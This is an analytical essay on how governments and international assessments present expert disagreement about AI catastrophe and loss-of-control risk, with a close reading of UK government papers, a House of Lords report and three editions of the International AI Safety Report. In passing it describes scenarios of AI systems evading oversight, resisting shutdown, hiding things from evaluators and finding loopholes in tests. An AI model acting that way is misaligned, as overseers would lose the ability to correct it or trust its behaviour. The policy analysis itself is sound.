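# Presenting Expert Disagreement about AI Risk to Governments without a Consensus Figure

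## Background: the estimates, the experts and the officials who read them

Governments that ask how likely artificial intelligence (AI) is to cause a catastrophe get answers that differ by orders of magnitude. There is no agreed figure, and some well-known specialists put the chance well below 1% while others put it above 50%. An official briefing a minister cannot settle this disagreement but still has to present it, as a single number, a range, a set of rival positions or a description in plain words.

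Experts' estimates of the probability of doom from AI, known in the field as "p(doom)", vary widely. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), an overview of AI dangers, lists Yann LeCun, founder of the company AMI Labs, at under 0.01%; Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, at 10–20%; and two AI safety researchers, Dan Hendrycks and Roman Yampolskiy, at over 80% and at 99.9%. Many of these numbers began as remarks in interviews or posts, and they change as people copy them. Yampolskiy's is 99% in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and 99.99% in a news explainer, Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Taken literally, the second figure implies a chance of avoiding doom a hundred times smaller than the first does.

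### What officials read, and what they use it for

Officials can instead read government-facing assessments, reports that summarise the evidence on AI risk for ministers and officials, usually without recommending policy. The British government wrote an early example, the discussion paper *Frontier AI* (2023), for the AI Safety Summit it hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Eight outside experts commented on it, and the government attached a notice saying the paper represented neither government policy nor the reviewers' views. The Government Office for Science, which gives ministers scientific advice, consulted more than 50 experts for a companion paper, *Future risks of frontier AI (Annex A)*.

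The countries at the summit also commissioned a recurring international assessment. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote its second edition, the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, with a team of more than 30 people. A panel nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations gave technical feedback. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, shared the secretariat, but the writers had full discretion over the content. They describe policymakers as facing an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may lock in measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

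Short briefings summarise these long documents for legislators. In October 2025 the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, spoke of future AI systems that might evade human oversight, and a member of the House of Lords tabled a question about it for debate on 8 January 2026. The House of Lords Library wrote peers a fifteen-minute briefing. On likelihood, its staff relied heavily on summaries of expert opinion in the 2025 edition of the international assessment and from the Government Office for Science, so peers were two steps removed from any individual expert. The staff told peers that experts disagree about when, if ever, the risk will become significant, and they gave no probability.

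Officials who read these estimates have limited money and staff, so they need to rank risks. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 AI risks to help with that ranking. Officials also decide what research to fund. The British government argued for more research on AI risk in its 2023 discussion paper, and the AI Security Institute now has one team working on ways to control AI systems and another funding work on alignment, meaning methods for making systems act as people intend.

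Expert disagreement is a bigger obstacle to regulation than to contingency planning. Britain had no AI-specific law at the time of the Lords debate, though ministers had promised one. Anyone drafting a rule on what an AI system may do inside a power grid, for example, needs some view of what could go wrong and how likely it is. Officials can write a contingency plan without agreement on the odds of an incident. The government commissioned RAND, an American research organisation, to study preparedness for loss-of-control incidents, and RAND's recommendations of July 2025 cover how to detect, escalate and contain one. The Government Office for Science also wrote five scenarios for 2030 so that policymakers could test proposals against each, and it stressed that the scenarios are not predictions.

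### Extinction, catastrophe and loss of control

"Doom" has no fixed meaning. As Scribner notes, some people mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. A briefing has to distinguish these outcomes and give a date for each.

Researchers often ask about outcomes broader than human extinction. Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, using several wordings. One covered "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" and had no deadline. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, participants estimated the probability of extinction by the end of 2100.

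Whoever writes the question decides what counts as a catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues included, for example, more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisational-scale damage to things like democratic norms, all within the five years to late 2030. The tournament's organisers defined it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. That is over 800 million people, about 800 times the death threshold Saeri and colleagues used.

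Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a scenario in which one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. They give no date and call the timing of the risk uncertain. Their definition does not require any deaths. The House of Lords Library told peers that the harm would depend on what the system could reach and what it was pursuing, and that access to weapons or financial systems would be more serious than access to something trivial. Some experts think loss of control could lead to extinction. Extinction could also happen without loss of control, if people deliberately used AI to build and release a weapon.

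Extinction is one kind of catastrophe, so a consistent expert cannot give extinction a higher probability than catastrophe by the same date. A later deadline cannot lower the probability of either. But an expert's probability of extinction by 2100 may be higher or lower than their probability of catastrophe by 2030, because both the outcome and the deadline differ.

That is why two experts can appear to disagree when they do not. The panel that Saeri and colleagues consulted gave a 21.5% chance of catastrophic harm by late 2030 from AI systems with dangerous capabilities, assuming business as usual. Saeri and colleagues also cite the tournament's figure of roughly 3% for extinction by AI this century. One person could hold both views, because an AI-driven cyberattack that cost the world $100 billion and killed nobody would count towards the first figure but not the second. But a minister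 who heard the higher number from one expert and the lower number from another would think they disagreed by a factor of seven.

News coverage in September 2026 mixed up outcomes and dates. The head of alignment science at the AI company Anthropic had written on X that AI could kill all humans, and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, attacked the figure as false precision. She quoted it correctly, then restated it as a chance of destruction "by 2030", which cuts the period from ten years to about four. At the news site Semafor, the headline of Chivers (2026), *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, presented well-known researchers as endorsing the extinction claim. But Chivers quotes one of them, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, on the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss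 of control in the very near term". Christiano called that risk "meaningful" and gave no number in the quotation.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | None | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Expert panel of Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm, from dangerous capabilities | Late 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
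| Tournament forecasters, as cited by Saeri and colleagues | Extinction from AI | End of the century | Roughly 3% |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science | Death of all humans | Ten years from September 2026 | Over 10% |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | "Very near term" | "Meaningful risk" |

### What "uncertain" can mean

Even with the outcome and the date fixed, the word "uncertain" in a briefing can cover three separate situations.

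An individual expert may be unsure and give an imprecise estimate in the form of a range. Hinton's estimate is 10–20%, and he told CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

Experts may also contradict one another. LeCun thinks the danger is tiny, and Yampolskiy thinks disaster is almost certain. Neither hedges much, so it would be wrong to tell a minister that they are unsure. Their views conflict without being imprecise. The reverse also happens, as when ten experts all answer "somewhere between 5% and 30%" and are very unsure but in complete agreement.

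The remaining possibility is that the evidence is missing. On loss of control, Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have done too little detailed work on how such an event would unfold, and that they cannot reliably tell whether the abilities and tendencies of today's systems would become dangerous.

Gaps in the evidence and conflicts between experts call for different responses from an official. Research can fill a gap. In a conflict, it is more useful to find the crux, a question whose answer would substantially change someone's estimate. The two situations also cause each other. The House of Lords Library reasoned that experts disagree because nobody knows how quickly the relevant capabilities will advance or whether AI systems would use them. Bengio and colleagues also trace the disagreement to differing assumptions about what future systems will be able to do, how they will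 tend to behave and where people will deploy them.

Experts sometimes differ only because they misunderstood a definition or had not thought the question through. Saeri and colleagues call this artificial disagreement. They ran three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. Disagreement that remains after this process is more likely to be real, although people can also move towards the group's view for bad reasons.

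### Who counts as an expert

The answer an official gets depends a good deal on whom the researchers asked. Domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the risk in question, here AI or AI risk. Superforecasters are generalists chosen for their accurate records on short-range questions, often about politics or economics. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included 169 people, roughly half from each group. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the domain experts typically worked in academic departments, research laboratories or think tanks.

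Domain experts and superforecasters both have a reasonable but incomplete claim to a minister's attention. Domain experts know the subject, but understanding how a technology works is a different skill from putting probabilities on its consequences. Superforecasters have shown that second skill on questions that resolve fairly soon, but nobody has a track record on human extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that the domain experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters, and that four months of discussion moved neither group much.

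"AI expert" is a loose label. A person can be very good at building AI systems without having studied how they might go wrong, and *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* reports that many AI experts had limited exposure to the core ideas of AI safety. UK government scientists also pointed out in 2023 that many of the experts who expected human-level AI soon had a commercial interest in it, while independent researchers generally could not see inside the leading models. Officials cannot solve this by excluding company employees, who may know the most about what is coming.

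Self-selection can affect a survey's results more than any other factor. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers an audience at Harvard University who answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 survey question before the event. Their mean was 50.5%, against 16.2% for the AI researchers. The changed wording and two years of AI progress may explain part of the gap, but people who attend an event on existential risk are unlikely to be representative of any wider group.

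### Ways of reporting the answers

Suppose five experts estimate a risk at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 80%. The median is the middle estimate when they are put in order, here 5%. The mean is the sum of the estimates divided by their number, here about 21%, and most of it comes from one expert's 80%. The distribution shows how many experts gave each estimate. An aggregation is any rule that turns many estimates into one, so the median and the mean are aggregations but the distribution is not.

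An assessment can report disagreement by giving the median, which fits in a sentence, or the whole distribution, usually as a chart. It can also describe named camps, which are groups of experts who share a conclusion and the main reasons for it. This tells the reader that one camp expects that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time, while another expects capable systems to evade their overseers.

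The writers can also choose not to give a number. They may instead use a verbal probability such as "unlikely", or, as the House of Lords Library did, describe the scenario and the gaps in the evidence without saying how likely the scenario is.

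## How the UK government's 2023 papers described the disagreement

The British government published a discussion paper by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and Annex A by the Government Office for Science, about a week before the Bletchley Park summit. Both are about "frontier AI", the government's name for the most capable general-purpose models. Neither contains a probability of catastrophe. Readers had to rely on words like "many", "some" and "others" to work out how expert opinion divided.

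### Whom the government asked

The UK government's discussion paper had eight outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, Paul Christiano, and Yoshua Bengio, who later led the international assessment. They only commented on the paper, so readers cannot assume that any of them agreed with a particular sentence.

The Government Office for Science consulted more widely, taking advice from experts, running workshops and sending out drafts between April and September 2023. The acknowledgements in the UK government's Annex A name 50 people. Seven of them worked at Google DeepMind, including its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, and others came from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The list also includes a professor of law, a research fellow in ophthalmology and Geoffrey Hinton. This is a sensible range of people to ask about AI in general, but it is not a sample of people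 who have studied catastrophic risk.

John McDermid, a professor of safety-critical systems, reviewed the discussion paper and advised on Annex A. The discussion paper also cites Bengio, another of its reviewers, in its footnotes as evidence that experts are worried.

### The evidence behind each "many"

The main passage on disagreement is in the discussion paper's section on loss of control. Officials wrote that the likelihood of losing control was controversial, "with many experts thinking the likelihood is very low" and some arguing that the subject distracts from present harms. In the next sentence, they wrote that many experts see losing control as "a real possibility" and think it could be permanent and catastrophic. They ended the section by calling catastrophic loss of control "a hypothetical and hotly disputed risk".

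The footnotes show what evidence the department had for each group.

| Who, in the discussion paper | What they think | Source in the footnotes |
|---|---|---|
| "Many experts" | Loss of control is very unlikely | One magazine essay (note 248) |
| "Some" | The subject distracts from present harms | The same essay (note 248) |
| "Many experts" | Loss of control is a real possibility | Warnings from Hinton and Bengio, and a public statement on extinction risk (note 249) |
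| "Some researchers" | Nobody can judge how plausible such scenarios are | The same essay (note 271) |
| "Others" | AI systems will reduce human control by default on the current path | One news report about the computer scientist Stuart Russell (note 272) |
| "Many, if not most, other researchers" | AI will not match people within twenty years, and it is not a concern | One survey of language-processing researchers and one magazine article (note 102) |

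The claim that "many" experts are sceptical has very little support. It rests on an essay by Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. The title fits the complaint about distraction, but an essay by two people cannot show that many experts hold any view about likelihood. The claim that "many" experts are worried has better support, because the signatories of the extinction statement include the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and over 100 AI professors.

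The worried group was not necessarily larger. BCS, the British professional body for computing, had an open letter calling AI a force for good rather than an existential threat, with over 1,300 signatures from "technologists and leaders". The department did not cite it. Signature counts are a poor measure of each group's size, since they mostly reflect which side organised a petition.

"Many" also doesn't specify what share of experts hold each view. In a field of 1,000 researchers, both of the department's sentences would be true whether 900 were sceptical and 100 worried, or the reverse. The two groups can even overlap, because the extinction statement calls for making the risk a global priority but contains no probability. A professor who puts the odds at 1% could sign it and also call the likelihood very low.

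The quantifiers also change within the paper. In the section's opening summary, "some experts" worry that AI systems will seek influence at humans' expense, while a few lines later "many experts" worry about losing control. These worries differ slightly, so the change may be deliberate. Sceptics are "many" in the section on loss of control, but in the conclusion only "some" think it very unlikely, and nothing in between explains the change.

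Officials documented their claims about timing much better. They reported that in some surveys of published machine-learning researchers, the median respondent gave a greater than 10% chance of human-level AI by 2035. Footnote 100 identifies three surveys, with 406, 296 and 734 respondents and response rates of 20%, 20% and 17%, and includes a caution about possible bias, which nobody had measured. Readers can use these details to decide how far to trust the surveys. The officials then contrasted these respondents with "other researchers" who do not expect human-level AI within twenty years. The word "other" is misleading because the same person could belong to both groups. Someone who gives a 15% chance by 2035 may well think human-level AI will probably not arrive by 2043.

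The discussion paper explains the reasons for the disagreement more fully, but it gives much more space to the case for concern than to the sceptics' case. Officials wrote that one route to loss of control would require an AI system to be disposed to reduce human control and able to do so despite countermeasures. They gave evidence on both requirements, such as laboratory examples of systems pursuing unintended goals and early signs of skill at manipulation and hacking. They covered the sceptics' reasons in a few clauses, saying that the necessary abilities may never arrive or that the systems may be easy to control. The department acknowledged in the introduction that the paper "focuses on evidence for risks".

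### Dates, camps and "highly unlikely" in Annex A

Staff at the Government Office for Science called quantitative forecasting "a limited tool" because it depends on assumptions about the future, can draw on too narrow a pool of experts, and often overestimates or underestimates technological progress. They had similar doubts about surveys of when AI will reach particular abilities, which have been run since the early 1970s. The surveys use different questions and definitions, and some have small samples, poor design or selection bias.

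The papers still reported some numbers, mostly dates. In surveys from 2011 to 2022, the date by which human-level AI was judged 50% likely ranged from 2040 to 2068. The experts the Office spoke to gave dates "from 2025 to 2070 to never" for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that performs at human level or better on most cognitive tasks. A note adds that these experts are not a representative sample.

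That range is more informative than "many" because it shows how far apart the experts were, though it doesn't show how many said "never". The staff also reported that several people at the leading laboratories thought some form of AGI was possible within five to ten years. They warned that commercial incentives were highly likely to influence what industry figures say, in private as well as in public.

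Annex A comes close to dividing experts into camps on the route to AGI. Some expected more computing power, data and money to keep producing breakthroughs with existing designs. Others thought this approach would run into limits without significant advances in design, algorithms and hardware. Some were in between. Annex A then lists four things that might make the approach falter: a shortage of computing power, an end to the steady gains from making models bigger, a lack of good training data, or slow adoption. Officials can watch for all four, so this is probably the most useful account of a disagreement in either paper. But it concerns how fast AI will improve, and people who agree on that can still disagree about the danger.

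The passage on existential risk, which Annex A defines as human extinction or societal collapse, is much vaguer. The staff wrote that there was "insufficient evidence to rule out" such a threat from future systems. That phrase doesn't indicate the size of the risk, since it fits a one-in-five chance as well as a one-in-a-million chance. The staff also gave no timeframe. They added that many experts consider the likelihood very low and see few plausible routes to such an outcome.

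The claim about existential risk has no footnote, and the staff did not say whether "many" experts meant those they had consulted or experts in general. They were more exact elsewhere. "Most experts we spoke to" agreed that risks would need policy intervention, and "the balance of opinion" was that freely available models would not catch up with those of the leading laboratories. The staff may have written only "many" about existential risk because nobody counted, or because it was not a majority.

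The next sentence in Annex A, about experts who worry that nobody can independently test such hypothetical scenarios, does have a footnote. The source is again Bender and Hanna's essay, but the numbering is off by one, so a reader who looks up note 114 finds *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. Hendrycks is the researcher who puts the probability of doom above 80%.

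The executive summary uses different wording again, saying that many experts see an existential threat as "highly unlikely". Annex A also reproduces the probability yardstick used by Britain's intelligence analysts, in which "highly unlikely" means 10–20% and "remote chance" means 0–5%. The staff presumably did not mean that sceptical experts put the chance of extinction or collapse at 10–20%, since that is Hinton's estimate and the discussion paper lists him among the worried experts.

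This vagueness is defensible, because the Office had spoken to a few dozen people whom it chose for convenience and breadth, and "31 of 50 experts" would have looked like a finding about the field. But the department had printed a count together with its weaknesses in footnote 100. The Office could have done the same, or at least written "many of those we consulted".

The staff did give reasons in Annex A, where they described three routes to catastrophe: a system that pursues its goals in harmful ways and avoids being switched off, a single company's model that fails after coming to control several key systems, and a gradual dependence on AI that people can no longer undo. They reported opposing views on whether developers could build reliable ways to shut future systems down, and traced this to uncertainty about whether a model would develop the goal of avoiding shutdown. This question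 looks like a crux, but the staff did not say how anyone's estimate of the risk depends on it.

### Five scenarios without odds

The Office's main alternative to forecasting was a set of scenarios for 2030. With help from more than 30 experts from industry and academia, its staff chose five things they could not predict: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how well countries cooperate. They combined these into five plausible scenarios.

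- In "Unpredictable advanced AI", open-source developers build highly autonomous agents in the late 2020s, and attackers use them before governments can respond.
- In "AI disrupts the workforce", narrower systems automate many jobs and cause a public backlash.
- In "AI 'Wild West'", a wide variety of moderately capable systems leads to more fraud and deception than authorities can handle.
- In "Advanced AI on a knife edge", a company launches what it calls an AGI. The system passes its safety checks, but evaluators suspect it may be hiding things from them.
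- In "AI disappoints", progress slows and investors move on.

None of the five scenarios has a probability, which does not mean that each has a one-in-five chance. The staff deliberately made the set gloomy by leaving out largely benign futures and assuming no new government intervention. That is reasonable for testing policies, but a minister who skims the scenarios might mistake them for a forecast. Existential risk comes up only in the "knife edge" scenario, and even there no existential catastrophe has happened by 2030.

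Officials can use the scenarios without settling how experts divide on catastrophe, though the scenarios do not help answer that question. Someone who thinks extinction from AI is absurd can still ask whether a policy would work in the "Wild West" scenario.

### How the press and scientists read the papers

The passage on existential risk has an alarming part and a reassuring part. *Insufficient evidence to rule out threat to humanity from AI*, a story on the Irish news site The Journal, led with the alarming part and gave the experts' "very low likelihood" in the second paragraph. The story also treated the discussion paper and Annex A as one document.

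Scientists disagreed about what the government had said. The Science Media Centre, which supplies British journalists with expert comment, published *expert reaction to PM speech on AI*, a collection of responses to the papers and to a speech Prime Minister Rishi Sunak gave on the same day. Stuart Armstrong, who co-founded a company working on AI alignment, wrote that the government had made "the bold claim" that frontier AI may pursue its own goals and destroy humanity. Gopal Ramchurn, a professor of AI at Southampton, thought the government was shifting its focus from existential risk towards "more real risks" such as misuse. Brent Mittelstadt of the Oxford Internet Institute was relieved at the attention to near-term harms.

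Harish Tayyar Madabushi of the University of Bath argued against regulating on the basis of existential threats, citing the "significant disagreement among researchers worldwide" and naming Yann LeCun. Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham thought the risks in the report were "not over-hyped" and wanted safeguards well before anyone was certain.

These were quick comments, several of them mainly about the speech, and none came from the ministers and officials the papers were for. Armstrong's reading is hard to reconcile with a text that calls the risk "hypothetical and hotly disputed". Even so, readers could easily find their own views in the papers. The clearest comparison of risks, plainer than any in the two government papers, came from Maria Liakata, a professor at Queen Mary University of London whom the Office had consulted for Annex A. She told the Science Media Centre that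 superintelligent systems driving humanity to extinction was "far less likely" than job disruption.

### The House of Lords committee's single verdict

Three months later, a parliamentary committee took the opposite approach and gave one answer. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee heard 41 expert witnesses and read over 900 pages of written evidence for its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (2024). Its specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, and at least two of its witnesses, McDermid and Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere, are also on the Annex A list.

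The committee judged it "almost certain" that existential risks, which it described as a global threat to human life, will not materialise within three years, and "highly likely" that they will not within a decade. It defined catastrophic risks as those causing more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in damage, and found them "not likely within three years" but impossible to rule out.

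This is far easier to use than the 2023 wording because it includes an outcome, a deadline and a likelihood. It can also turn out to be wrong, and the deadline for its three-year part is February 2027.

It is hard to see how the peers got from the evidence to their conclusion, though. Blunsom told the committee that he did not see a strong existential risk from large language models. Russell said that such models were "a piece of the puzzle", and that he could not be certain researchers would need more than 20 years to supply what was missing. After a few more such opinions, the peers wrote that the evidence indicated "a non-zero likelihood (remote chance)", but they did not explain how they had weighed Russell against Blunsom. They reduced the disagreement to a remark that the possibility and timing remain a matter of concern "for some in the expert community".

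The yardstick in Annex A defines "highly likely" as 80–90%. If the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee was using that scale, its verdict leaves a 10–20% chance of an existential catastrophe within a decade, which is above the 5% maximum for a "remote chance".

The committee also reused the discussion paper's survey evidence but lost much of its detail. The department's "published machine learning researchers" became "industry respondents", the "greater than 10%" chance became 10%, and "many, if not most, other researchers" became "others". In the executive summary, the peers called wider concerns about existential risk "exaggerated". This went further than the section on that risk, which ends with the hope that such concerns will decline.

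A single verdict is easy to quote accurately, and IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus* printed the report's sentence on existential risk with both its deadlines. The verdict did not settle the matter among politicians. When peers debated the report on 21 November 2024, in the sitting recorded as the House of Lords' *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024), one speaker praised the committee's thoroughness and accepted its prediction of "epoch-defining changes", but was still "deeply worried" about the risks of developing the technology so quickly with so little regulation.

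## How the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel describe it

The UK's 2023 papers came from one government, but two international groups have since begun telling governments what experts think about AI risk. The team behind the International AI Safety Report has produced an interim report and two full editions, and a United Nations (UN) scientific panel began publishing in July 2026. The international team's three passages on loss of control contain no probability, and the UN panel also declined to give one when it wrote about the subject in September 2026. Both groups describe the disagreement in words, and their wording keeps changing.

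### Who writes the international report

Yoshua Bengio has chaired every edition of the report. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), had 75 contributing experts. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) had 96, and Bengio and colleagues put the number at over 100 in February 2026.

Most of these people advise or review. In 2026 Bengio led the writing team together with two lead writers and three chapter leads. Outside specialists read the early drafts. A combined draft then went to an Expert Advisory Panel nominated by governments and international organisations, a group of prominent researchers serving as senior advisers, and reviewers from companies and civil society. The writers and the chair considered the comments and used them "where appropriate".

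Governments therefore choose some of the reviewers but have no vote on the text. The 2026 edition specifies that the advisory panel gave only technical feedback. This limit matters because some nominees have been government officials. In 2025, the American nominee worked at the Department of Commerce, and the British nominee was chief scientific adviser to the department that had written the 2023 discussion paper. The United States had a nominee for both earlier editions but does not appear in the 2026 list of nominating countries.

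The writers decide the content, and the chair has "ultimate responsibility" for it. According to a disclaimer, the text does not necessarily represent the views of the chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any government. Officials who want the personal views of Bengio, or of Geoffrey Hinton, a senior adviser in 2025 and 2026, have to find them elsewhere.

Bengio kept AI companies out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 edition, and the 2026 edition lists 18 companies, now including OpenAI. An asterisk in the references marks work that an AI company published or that company staff largely wrote, which helps readers judge commercial influence. But readers cannot see which sentences changed after a company commented.

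Many of the contributors also appear in other assessments. John McDermid, who contributed to both of the UK's 2023 papers and to the House of Lords inquiry, has been a senior adviser to all three editions. Gopal Ramchurn and Nicole Wheeler, who commented on the 2023 papers for the Science Media Centre, later joined, Ramchurn as a senior adviser and Wheeler as a writer. Some overlap is unavoidable because the number of specialists is limited, but an official who finds the same view in four documents has not necessarily heard from four separate groups of experts.

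### Whether a dissenter can go on record

Bengio and the secretariat tried to bring the advisory panel to a consensus on the 2024 interim report, and they offered to print the views of members who still disagreed with the near-final draft. The "Differing views" page, just before the glossary, has comments only from Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish government's nominee. He found the tone "excessively negative" and worried that policymakers would think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also asked for more on social effects and on human rights assessments.

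Seoighe did not challenge anything about likelihood. The offer also went only to the advisory panel. The senior advisers, who included Stuart Russell, Arvind Narayanan and (until he took a government job) Paul Christiano, had no equivalent offer. So although more than 30 nominees could have used the page, it is weak evidence of agreement about loss of control.

The contents pages of the 2025 and 2026 editions list no section for differing views. Instead, the contributors acknowledge their disagreement collectively. In both 2024 and 2025 they wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", and in 2026 that they "differ on some points". Neither sentence identifies who disagreed or about what.

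The chair, Bengio, has had more room to give his own views. After the 2025 edition was written, OpenAI announced test results for a model called o3, and Bengio added a signed note. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including him, had until recently thought out of reach. He also told readers to bear in mind that AI had gained capabilities since the team wrote its risk assessments. A signed note is a simple way to print one person's view without presenting it as everyone's, and it would work equally well for a dissenting adviser.

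### Three versions of one passage

In all three editions of the International AI Safety Report, the section on loss of control opens with a box of key points that includes a sentence on how expert opinion is divided.

| | May 2024 | January 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions | Implausible; likely; low likelihood but severe | Implausible; likely; modest likelihood but severe | Implausible; likely enough to merit attention, given the severity |
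| Deadline | None | "Next several years" in the executive summary, none in the box | None |
| Why experts disagree | No agreed method of assessment; different expectations about progress and about society's response | Mixed evidence that is hard to extrapolate from | Different views on capabilities, propensities and deployment |
| Executive summary | Mentions the disagreement without listing the positions | Lists all three positions | Does not mention the disagreement |

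The wording changed slightly between the 2024 and 2025 editions. The 2024 edition describes experts in the middle group as seeing a "low-likelihood" risk, while the 2025 edition uses "modest-likelihood". Neither passage explains the change, which may reflect a shift in opinion or only a stylistic edit. A minister comparing the two editions could reasonably think that the cautious experts had become more worried.

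The 2025 edition was also more useful to busy readers, because its executive summary listed all three positions and gave a rough time frame. The time frame matters because someone who thinks loss of control is likely by 2060 might still call it implausible within the next several years. But the box that opens the section itself omits the time frame, so readers of the summary and readers of the section saw answers to slightly different questions.

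The 2026 International AI Safety Report reduces the three positions to two. Some experts consider loss of control implausible, and others see it as "sufficiently likely" to merit attention because it could be so severe. An expert who puts the risk at 3% and one who puts it at 80% now belong to the same group. Officials can no longer learn from this sentence that some experts think loss of control will probably happen, which was arguably the most important information in the older version. The new wording also mixes an estimate with a judgement about priorities, because whether a 3% risk deserves attention depends on what else a government has to deal with.

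There is a case for cutting the list to two positions. A list running from "implausible" through "modest" to "likely" makes the middle position look like the sensible compromise, and nobody had shown that most experts held it. But listing two positions makes experts look evenly split, and none of the editions gives the number on each side. Readers therefore have no protection against false balance, where two views seem equally well supported when they are not.

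### What the 2026 edition added, and what it dropped

The biggest improvement in the 2026 report is its explanation of expert disagreement. Bengio and colleagues separate capabilities, propensities (how systems tend to behave) and deployment, so an official can ask an adviser about each in turn. For instance, two experts may both expect very capable systems and disagree only about whether those systems would resist being shut down.

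The 2026 report also gives the sceptics' reasons. It cites four sources for the sceptical view and six for the view that outcomes as extreme as human extinction are plausible. In 2023 the British government cited a single magazine essay for its claim that "many" experts were sceptical, and the 2025 report cites no source for its sentence listing the three positions.

Deployment is partly a matter of policy. The 2026 report singles out how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI system can reach, and what it has permission to do, all of which a government can restrict. Bengio and his team made a similar point in the 2024 interim report, writing that views on several AI risks often differ because people have different expectations of society's efforts to limit them. If an expert's estimate depends on what governments do, a minister who asks for a probability is partly asking the expert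 to predict the minister's own decisions.

The 2024 edition of the International AI Safety Report said the disagreement about loss of control was hard to resolve because there was no agreed method for assessing its likelihood. The boxes of key points in later editions leave this out, although it is useful because it directly explains why the report gives no figure.

The 2025 edition included a conditional judgement that was more informative than its list of positions. Bengio and his team wrote that if AI progress was extremely rapid, nobody could rule out systems developing sufficient abilities for loss of control within several years. If progress was slower, they thought this "unlikely". The first half has the same weakness as the phrase in Annex A about being unable to rule out an existential threat, since it fits almost any probability. The second half is a substantive claim, and together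 the two give officials a reason to watch the speed of progress. The 2026 section on loss of control has no equivalent and describes the timeline only as uncertain.

The team also became less careful about one piece of evidence. The 2024 report mentioned the public statement on extinction risk, which the British government had also cited, but noted that it does not explicitly refer to loss of control. The 2025 report dropped this caveat and described loss of control as one of the concerns that led people to sign. This may be true of many signatories, but the text they signed doesn't show it.

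### A definition that moved

The definitions differ in the outcome they describe as well as in their wording. The 2024 definition described a future in which society can no longer meaningfully constrain some AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision), even after it becomes clear that they are causing harm. The 2025 definition described systems operating outside anyone's control, with "no clear path to regaining control". The 2026 definition requires that regaining control be impossible or extremely costly.

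The 2025 edition also distinguished between active and passive loss of control. In an active case, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, for example by hiding what they are doing. In a passive case, people hand over important decisions to AI systems and stop checking those decisions, because the systems are too fast or complex to oversee or because people have come to trust them. The 2025 section was mostly about active cases. The 2026 edition limits the section to active cases and moves part of the passive problem to a chapter on human autonomy.

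These editorial choices are sensible, but they make the editions hard to compare. Someone who thinks passive loss of control is likely and active loss of control is implausible could fairly be counted in the "likely" group in 2025 and the "implausible" group in 2026 without having changed their mind.

The three editions differ less on current systems. The 2024 and 2025 editions reported broad agreement that the AI of the time could not cause loss of control. The 2026 edition stated as fact that current systems lacked the capabilities to cause it, but added that they showed early signs of those capabilities. Its evidence stopped before December 2025, a long time ago in this field.

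### The missing disagreement in the 2026 summary

The 2026 report's section on loss of control begins on page 76, and few ministers will read that far. The executive summary covers the subject in three sentences. It defines the scenario, states that current systems cannot yet cause it, and reports that models have become better at recognising tests and finding loopholes in them. Someone who reads only the summary would not learn that experts disagree about how likely loss of control is.

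The 2026 summary had room to mention the disagreement about loss of control. A few lines further down, under labour markets, it says that economists disagree about the size of future effects and gives each side's view in half a sentence. The 2025 summary also included the three positions on loss of control. The 2026 edition doesn't explain the omission. The writers may have preferred to use the space for new evidence, since anyone who had read the previous edition already knew about the disagreement.

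The 2025 sentence survives in the Singapore Consensus, a statement of priorities for AI safety research by researchers who met in Singapore in April 2025. Bengio was an author of both documents. Because the Consensus took the sentence from the report, an official who finds the same three positions in both has no additional evidence for them.

The sentence matters less in a research agenda than in a risk assessment, because a funder can back research on controlling AI systems without deciding whether the danger is modest or likely. The *Singapore Consensus 2026* has a section on controlling and evaluating highly capable systems, and its companion report sets out principles such as human oversight and the ability to interrupt an AI agent. People in any of the three groups could support most of that.

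### Numbers for the pace of progress

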